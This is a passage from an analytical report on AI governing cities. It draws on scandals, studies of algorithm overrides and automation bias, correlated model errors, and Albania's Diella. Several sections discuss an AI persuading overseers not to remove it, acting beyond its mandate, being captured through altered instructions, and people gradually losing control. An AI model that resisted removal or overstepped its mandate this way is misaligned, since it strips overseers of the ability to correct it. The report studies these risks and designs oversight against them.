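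Postmasters complained almost as soon as Horizon arrived, and members of Parliament took up their cause. The postmasters formed an alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them eventually sued. The High Court accepted their main arguments in two judgments in 2019, about 20 years after the rollout began. The Post Office had stopped its own prosecutions based on Horizon in 2013, but most of the convictions stood for another decade. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the authorities have quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 act of Parliament.

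The full number of victims is still not known. In July 2025, the inquiry counted about 10,000 people eligible for compensation. By September 30, 2026, the government had paid about £1.73 billion to over 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### What simple systems can show about capable ones

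The Robodebt and Horizon scandals show how one fault spreads through many decisions, and how long it can last after people have noticed it. They don't show how often a capable AI would err, because Robodebt applied a crude formula and Horizon kept accounts. They also don't show how common such failures are, because governments hold inquiries into the systems that fail, not into the thousands that work.

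A capable AI would probably have seen that averaging misstates a student's income, but that might not have been enough, because people had already seen it. According to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government adopted the scheme as a budget measure, so admitting the fault would have meant giving up expected savings. If the Post Office had admitted its own fault, it would have had to reopen its prosecutions. In both cases, a capable AI would have helped only if it had been free to report the problem and somebody had been willing to act on it.

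In both countries, courts that the responsible agency did not control made the correction, after people it had harmed brought cases. If one AI also decided appeals, a fault in its reasoning could affect the appeal as well as the original decision. This is the strongest lesson for AI rule from the two countries, because it doesn't depend on how simple the original system was.

### Whether several AIs would fail separately

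A government could try to reduce the risk by running several AIs. Suppose three systems each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong about every claim, and the government follows the majority. If the faults are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong about every claim falls to about 1 in 3,400. If half of each system's risk comes from a cause all three share, the chance falls only to about 1 in 200. Running three copies of the same model protects against a broken computer, but the copies share any mistaken belief the model acquired in training.

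Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
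| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Choosing models from different developers reduced shared mistakes only modestly. On Helm, two models' wrong answers matched about 2 percentage points more often if the same company made both, and about 13.5 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy added only 5 points, while a shared company or a shared underlying architecture each added about 7. A government that picked the three most accurate systems from three companies could still get models that made many of the same mistakes.

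These figures have two limitations. They don't measure how often models are wrong on the same questions, which is what matters for a yes-or-no decision, because two wrong answers to such a question always match. Some of the shared mistakes may also be errors in the answer key, which make up a growing share of apparent mistakes as models improve. But Kim and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues, also from 2025, which used a different measure that accounts for the probabilities models assign to each answer and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

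All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. If greater accuracy still goes with more shared errors, the best systems of 2026 make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are the same across systems.

Overlapping errors also make AI systems less reliable as auditors of each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A government that used its current AI to evaluate a replacement might therefore reject a better system.

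The effect on individuals was clearest in a simulated job market. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked people at random and independently. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so error may not explain the whole gap. But the result does show that applying to 20 firms can give a person far fewer than 20 independent chances.

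Giving several AIs different objectives so that they check one another, as Rost suggests, wouldn't be enough if they had all learned the same false beliefs. A government would have to measure how often they fail together and choose them partly on that basis, even if this meant rejecting a slightly more accurate system.

### Economic growth under autocrats

Human autocrats provide a longer record of what happens when one person decides for everyone. Comparing growth under different leaders can mislead, because a recession may bring down a leader who didn't cause it. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

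They found that growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, and that the effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders faced fewer constraints. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, that would make an economy about a third larger than it would otherwise be.

Some successors did better than the leaders they replaced and others did worse, so this is evidence about how much the choice of ruler matters, not about whether autocracy is better or worse on average. Similarly, *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira, 2002) found that growth rates across countries varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and that both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies.

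Other differences could explain part of that spread. Many autocracies are poor or depend on exporting a few commodities, and either can make growth unstable. Their statistics are also less trustworthy. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with satellite images of nighttime lights and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent.

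The wider spread of results probably carries over to AI rule, because a ruler no one can block or correct can put both good and disastrous policies into effect without delay. The problem with statistics may carry over too if an AI compiles the figures people use to judge it.

The size of the effect in autocracies does not apply to rule by an AI. Autocrats gain power through inheritance, coups and party struggles, while a government could test an AI before appointing it and restore an earlier version if a new one performed badly. If the candidates that passed were all about equally good, choosing between them would matter much less than choosing between autocrats.

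An AI could be riskier in other respects. All 57 leaders in the study eventually died, so their countries got new rulers without anyone having to remove the old ones. An AI has no natural lifespan, so a failed one could stay in power unless people kept the ability to remove it. Autocrats also rule one country each, and their worst mistakes happen at different times. If 50 governments appointed the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once.

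Rost discusses Cincinnatus as an example of one-person rule that ended as planned. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within 16 days and then resigned. Rost attributes the success of such arrangements to the society around the dictator, which expected him to leave and could make him suffer if he didn't. Neither the expectation nor the threat would restrain an AI that was far more capable than the people watching it and did not care about its reputation.

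### Faulty updates and compromised suppliers

An AI that governed well for years could still fail suddenly because of a change to its software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had to be repaired by hand. They belonged to thousands of separate organizations and failed together only because they received the same update.

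An update to an AI ruler could do similar damage without any visible crash. A new version might give slightly less weight to one district's interests, and every decision would shift at once. Releasing the update in a few towns first would expose large errors while the old version still made most decisions, but it would reveal little about errors that appear only in rare emergencies or only after years.

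Attackers can also reach many victims through one trusted supplier. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers, including several United States government agencies, installed the updates, following the normal advice to keep software up to date. About nine months passed before a security company that was itself a victim discovered the attack. The hackers exploited only a small fraction of these customers, so the number of installations overstates the damage.

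An AI ruler would depend on suppliers of chips, data centers, training data and software. Three AIs from three developers could run in the same data center or learn from the same tampered documents, and one attack could then corrupt all three. The number of AIs is therefore a poor measure of how many independent failures it would take to corrupt them all.

### Capture by whoever sets the AI's goals

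The AI might also work as intended but serve the wrong people. Anyone who can change its objective can change every later decision without persuading any voter or official. That person could be an employee of the developer, one of the company's owners, an intruder or a member of the elected government.

In a small example from May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so out of place. A subtler change, such as one to how an AI weighs one region's interests, could go unnoticed for much longer.

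A human ruler who wants to misuse power normally needs many people to cooperate. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that none of them refuses or exposes it is about 13 percent. If three engineers could carry out the same order by altering an AI, and each had the same 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that none of them would is about 94 percent.

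Robodebt and Horizon suggest that the first figure is too optimistic about officials. Many people knew or should have known that something was wrong, but the systems kept running. Officials work for the same employer and fear the same consequences, so their decisions to stay silent are correlated too. Even so, an organization with many employees leaves witnesses and documents, and both inquiries used these to reconstruct what had happened. Replacing those employees with one AI could remove much of that evidence, unless the AI kept records that its controllers couldn't alter.

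Good performance could also make capture more rewarding over time. Rost describes three ways an AI with limited powers might acquire more. Legislatures may give it authority over new subjects because it did well on the first ones. In a crisis it may act beyond its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because the action worked. And since most problems overlap, the boundaries of its mandate will be unclear from the start. Each expansion could be reasonable at the time but would increase what someone could gain by seizing control of the AI.

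Accuracy tests might not detect the seizure, since a captured AI could still forecast the river perfectly while placing flood barriers to protect its controller's property. Outsiders would need to see the AI's objective and every change to it to catch this, much as the Robodebt commission wanted experts to see the rules behind automated decisions. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each change would also make capture harder, but would slow urgent repairs.

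## How well people review and override automated decisions

In the veto model, people block half of all failed decisions and a tenth of sound ones. Studies of judges and doctors who can overrule an algorithm suggest that real reviewers often do much worse.

### Judges who can overrule a risk score

Many American judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. The score estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another offense, and it comes with a recommendation that judges may overrule. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether the judges in one large mid-Atlantic city improved on the algorithm when they overruled it.

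Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would detain, which shows how such people tend to behave. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with each judge's release rate unchanged.

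On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had picked cases to overrule at random. In the veto model, objections from the latter group carry no information. Roughly another fifth of judges chose better than at random but still did worse than the algorithm, which can happen when good recommendations greatly outnumber bad ones.

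The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A flood council might likewise start blocking sound orders after news of another city's AI failure.

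These risk scores are not very good predictors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in courts, cites an analysis in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If most judges can't improve on a tool that weak, they would probably find it harder to improve on a much more capable AI.

The review also finds that judges often overrule these tools, that the tools have had at most modest effects on decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overrides help. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study in Virginia in which judges gave young defendants lenient sentences despite high risk scores. This was not necessarily a mistake, because a judge may think youth makes someone less blameworthy. Angelova and colleagues could score overrides only because bail law requires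 judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. If a council overrules an AI because the council weighs a district's interests differently, nobody can score the override this way.

Reviewers also respond to their own incentives. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found in a natural experiment that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the algorithm can share the blame if something goes wrong. Public scrutiny doesn't seem to solve this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

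### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Experimenters can measure it by planting errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The last column of the table applies the veto inequality to the results, assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad.

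| Radiologists' experience | Wrong suggestions they corrected | Correct suggestions they replaced with a wrong rating | AI error rate above which their review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

The inexperienced radiologists were as likely to reject a correct suggestion as to fix a wrong one. Even the very experienced ones would lower an AI's accuracy from 95 percent to about 80 percent if they kept rejecting correct suggestions and fixing wrong ones at the same rates. Those rates might change, because doctors who knew the AI was so accurate would probably reject fewer of its suggestions, good and bad. Mammogram ratings also involve fine distinctions, and competent doctors disagree on them, which inflates the third column. But the gap between the experience groups is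 large, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar advantage for better-trained doctors in a small simulation of breast imaging.

The veto model's original stakes make an unblocked failure a thousand times as harmful as a wrongful block. At those stakes, review by the very experienced group does more good than harm if the AI fails in more than about 1 in 2,600 decisions.

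Teaching people about AI may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that compared AI-trained physicians given partly wrong advice with others given error-free advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that physicians in a randomized trial of this kind showed significant automation bias.

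### Time pressure, explanations and Green's critique

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its answers are harder to check. It also finds that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In a simulated diagnostic study it cites, 223 health professionals who received wrong AI advice did significantly worse than they did without any.

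Lack of time makes checking even harder. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, points out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (reported in Hindi, *Green*, 2025). Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a city employs ten people to review them. In an eight-hour day, each reviewer has about 29 seconds per decision, which isn't enough to read most files, let alone find a fault in the AI's reasoning.

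In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get the public's approval.

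Newer evidence mostly supports the point about the first flaw, although the best tenth of bail judges show that some people can oversee an algorithm well. The second flaw is more serious for AI rule. A city might accept a riskier AI because people can veto its decisions. If the reviewers catch few failures, the city could end up less safe than if it had used a weaker AI with no veto.

### Whether skill fades with reliance

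People who stop making decisions may lose the ability to judge them. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. After that, the exam date determined at random whether doctors used the tool. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

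The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, but not significantly in statistical terms. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the patients before and after differed somewhat. Zhou notes that the researchers adjusted for several differences but didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects how much they find.

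A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards, but the gain that remained after they stopped disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors.

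The two larger studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. If so, officials who had relied on an AI might recover their judgment once they governed without it. But these doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas council members who had never chosen a flood barrier themselves would have no skill to recover.

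This loss of skill would matter more for replacing an AI than for vetoing its decisions. If reviewers caught a fifth fewer failures, about the relative decline in Poland, the veto in the original model would be worthwhile once failures exceeded about 1 in 4,000 decisions instead of 1 in 5,000, which is a small change. But if the city dismissed its AI, officials with the same loss of skill would have to make every decision.

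### An AI that persuades its overseers

A ruling AI could defend its decisions in conversation, unlike the systems that advised the judges and doctors in these studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

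The debaters then practiced against the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Speakers who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell when claims were false. The correlation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the speaker had lied was only 0.05.

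A failed AI's explanations could be dangerous because a detailed but false defense could be as convincing as a true one. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. If, just before a vote, a failed AI spoke to all the residents who wanted to remove it and changed the minds of 48 percent of them, support for removal would fall from 60 percent to about 31 percent.

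Real overseers may be harder to persuade. The listeners were paid volunteers discussing public policy, not auditors with access to records and a duty to check them. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller with people who already knew more about the issue. The effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But an AI governing a city could talk to its residents every week, and nobody has measured the effect of repeated conversations over years.

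### Institutions that no longer need people

Reviewers who detect every failure still can't protect people if the government can ignore them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions without a sudden seizure of power. Governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because governments depend on their work, taxes and military service. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do the work, AI-run companies pay the taxes and machines keep order, a government loses these reasons to serve people.

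Competition could reduce human control over decisions even if nobody wants that result. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from faster rivals. Changes in one area can then speed up changes in another. For example, companies that no longer employ people might lobby for laws that reduce human influence. Elections might continue, but officials would have less and less need to respect the results.

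*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote for some time and could use their votes to tax AI companies, slow automation or write protections into a constitution.

Perhaps the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can keep legal power after they lose economic importance. Governments rarely need pensioners' labor, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. Norway's government gets a large share of its income from oil and gas, which employ few people, and still answers to its voters. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its officials, police and soldiers are still people who can refuse unlawful orders. The example suggests that voters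 can keep control of a government that doesn't need their money if they secured that control beforehand. It is less reassuring for a city where the ruling AI also commands the police and counts the votes.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes many systems for law enforcement and for deciding who gets public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output and ignore or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or a similar procedure. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

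These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to Leaseurope, a trade association, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into other products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that if a type of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, developers can keep selling it without additional obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

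Article 14 gives overseers the ability to overrule a system but doesn't require evidence that they overrule it in the right cases. A bail court could comply with Article 14 even if most of its overrides were no better than random. Green's proposal would require such evidence before a government adopted the system.

### Designing a better veto

A city could first test its reviewers by secretly mixing known errors into the decisions they check. With about 100 planted errors, it could estimate the share they catch to within roughly 10 percentage points. It could also include decisions known to be sound, to measure how often they wrongly object. The city could then give more weight to reviewers who perform like the best bail judges. This works only for questions with correct answers. For others, the city could adapt the admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*,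 which showed reviewers one or the other of two equally defensible algorithmic scores for an application. If a council's judgment changed with the score, its approval would be weak evidence that the AI had weighed the values well.

Random audits would ease the time pressure. If the ten reviewers checked 100 of the day's 10,000 decisions, they would have 48 minutes for each. If a fault affected 1 percent of decisions and reviewers recognized half of the faulty ones they saw, they would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one within five working days. If they also objected to sound decisions at the 10 percent rate, they would make about ten wrong objections a day, so somebody would have to examine their objections. A single catastrophic order would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled, so people should still review all the largest decisions.

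Requiring several reviewers to agree can filter out wrongful objections, but only if each reviewer has some ability to tell failures from sound decisions. The table uses the radiologists' rates and assumes that three reviewers judge independently.

| Objections needed | Very experienced: failures blocked | Very experienced: sound decisions blocked | Inexperienced: failures blocked | Inexperienced: sound decisions blocked |
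|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 45.5% | 17.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Two of three | 43.3% | 8.3% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| All three | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With experienced reviewers, the two-of-three rule, under which two reviewers must object to block a decision, halves the number of wrongful blocks and still catches nearly as many failures. Inexperienced reviewers block sound and failed decisions at about the same rate under every rule. The gain from experienced reviewers would be smaller if they tended to make the same errors, so reviewers, like voters, should record their judgments before they read the AI's arguments.

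A second AI that decides every case in parallel could show reviewers which decisions to check. If two systems are each wrong 1 percent of the time and err independently, they disagree on about 2 percent of yes-or-no decisions, and the ruling AI is wrong in half of those. Even mediocre reviewers help when the ruling AI is wrong that often. At their measured rates, the very experienced radiologists would settle about 64 percent of such disputes correctly, although disputed cases may be harder than average. But reviewers would never see mistakes that both systems made. The second AI would also be ready to take over if the ruling AI were dismissed. None of these studies tested such an arrangement in a government.

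If the AI serves fixed terms, the persuasion experiments suggest two more rules. A city could bar the AI from discussing its own renewal for several months before the vote, because most of the effect of a single conversation fades in that time. It could also limit the length and speed of the AI's messages to its overseers. Neither rule has been tested in elections, and an AI under such limits would still argue about as well as a champion debater.

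Regular practice in governing without the AI seems sensible, but the colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice a city would need. The Polish doctors kept performing many colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate apparently fell anyway. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether and then did as well as they had before. If that difference is real, an occasional day of unaided decisions might do little to preserve officials' skill, and the city might have to govern without its AI for months at a time.

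## AI officials and AI candidates so far

No city has handed its government to an AI. Since 2018, though, several governments and candidates have given an AI system an official title or promised to do so. A title is weak evidence of power, so for each case we need to know what the system decided, who controlled it and whose decision took legal effect.

### Diella's appointment

The best-known case is Diella ("sun" in Albanian), which Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented in September 2025 as the world's first AI minister. It began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*.

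Rama put Diella in charge of public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods and services. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he promised Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favoritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the job as assessing every bid independently and objectively. On that description, the AI would decide who won public contracts.

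The legal documents gave Diella much less authority. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the president's decrees of September 12 and 15, 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A person therefore had legal control of the system from the beginning. Ta Nea reports that Rama later joked that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father".

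The case for an AI in this job is that human officials may favor their friends and relatives. Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", and the European Union, which he wants Albania to join by 2030, demands progress against corruption. In a speech the government played in parliament, the avatar claimed to have no relatives to favor and no friends to reward with contracts. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or enabled a fraud, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

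Nobody could have quickly verified the promise of corruption-free tenders. If auditors examined about 3,000 randomly chosen tenders and found no corruption, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tenders was corrupt. If they could recognize only half of the corrupt tenders, they would need to examine about 6,000 to reach the same conclusion.

### What Diella has done in procurement

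There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract. El HuffPost's *El colmo de la corrupción* reports that in practice it is an interface for requesting documents and booking appointments, and that evaluating bids is the next step. In September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* reported that journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had found its role in tenders unclear, and that the head of procurement considered the system still in development.

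In a video described in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the government claims that Diella has handled more than 3 million interactions on the public services website since January 2025 and helped issue more than 160,000 officially sealed documents. A new version that accepts requests in ordinary language handles about 20,000 interactions a day. The government also says in the video that Diella will help transform procurement. These figures suggest that many people use the assistant, but they don't measure its accuracy or its competence at judging bids.

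Rama's description of the role has also changed. El País quotes him denying that the government was delegating final decisions to Diella, whose job was to process data and give fast answers. At the launch of a new centralized procurement system, he announced a second AI, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he rejected early suggestions that the process would be closed off on Diella's screen, and said anyone with concerns would be able to follow it and check it by hand.

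Manual checks are a real safeguard because losing bidders know the business and have a strong reason to look for mistakes. A second AI may add less if the same agency gives both systems the same records.

### The lawsuit over Diella's face and voice

Anila Bisha, an actress at Albania's National Theatre, supplied the avatar's face and voice. According to NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026), her contract covered only the e-Albania assistant and ran until December 31, 2025. She sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million. In Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha*, she complains that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her too. The government denies misusing her image. 24 Ore's *Aktorja Anila Bisha kërkoi të pezullohet “Diella”, reagon qeveria* quotes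 a spokeswoman who called the claim baseless but left the decision to the court.

In February 2026, an administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend the avatar while the case continued. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi, Gjykata Administrative rrëzon* (2026) reported that the judge had also refused damages. But Ta Nea reported that the main case was going ahead, which fits better with Radio Nacional's account that the ruling applied only until the court decided the dispute.

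The lawsuit is about Bisha's rights over her likeness and has little to do with who governs. If she had won the suspension, the government could have given the assistant another face and voice without changing any decision about a tender.

### The investigation of the agency that built it

AKSHI's leaders are under investigation for rigging tenders. In December 2025, a court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that by August 2026 prosecutors had charged both with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization, but had not indicted anyone. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. No court has convicted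 any of the accused.

Prosecutors allege that officials favored a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. According to Tirana Times, they also allege that suspects used threats and violence to make competitors drop their appeals, and that some businessmen took part in tenders only for show. Prosecutors suspect the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped in 2025 because his company had appealed against more than a dozen of AKSHI's tenders.

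The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, and nobody has shown that anyone manipulated the system. A story that an AI minister was itself caught stealing is false. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) explains that it came from a Croatian satirical website and that the speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament repeated it as fact.

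Even so, if the allegations are true, they expose weaknesses in the promise of clean tenders. The people who build a system can bias it. Holod cites Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, who asked whether Diella's creators could have set it up to let dubious contracts through. In 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, the digital policy expert Erjon Curraj points out that even the most advanced AI depends on the people who supply its data, maintain it and check its results.

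The second weakness would remain even if the AI were perfectly honest. Suppose three firms offer to supply a computer system for €8 million, €9 million and €12 million, and threats make the two cheaper firms withdraw. An AI that compares bids perfectly would still choose the €12 million bid, the only one left, and the corrupt tender would make the state overpay by €4 million. A well-designed system might detect that low bidders kept withdrawing and raise an alarm, but an honest person would have to respond to it.

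### The Constitutional Court's ruling

By September 2026, Rama was defending Diella while rejecting rule by an AI. At the United Nations General Assembly on September 25, he denied that Albania had transferred sovereignty from people to machines. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy" and that every decision with public impact must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it.

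Two weeks later, on October 8, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members of parliament to annul the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. The members argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry and giving the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or the law. *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that the decrees remain in force.

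The court published its reasons on November 9. It considered three ways in which it might have reviewed the appointment and found that none was available:

- It can review general legal rules, but these provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and created no new powers or institutions by themselves.
- It can settle disputes over constitutional powers, but the members of parliament had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.
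- It can review whether an official is eligible for office, but the decrees did not make Diella a member of the Council of Ministers or any other kind of official.

The court therefore never decided whether the appointment was constitutional, as ATV also notes. The government won partly because the AI did not legally hold the office of minister.

The court's ruling describes Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and serves as a tool for processing procurement data. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court as adding that Diella isn't a ministry either, since it has no organizational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own.

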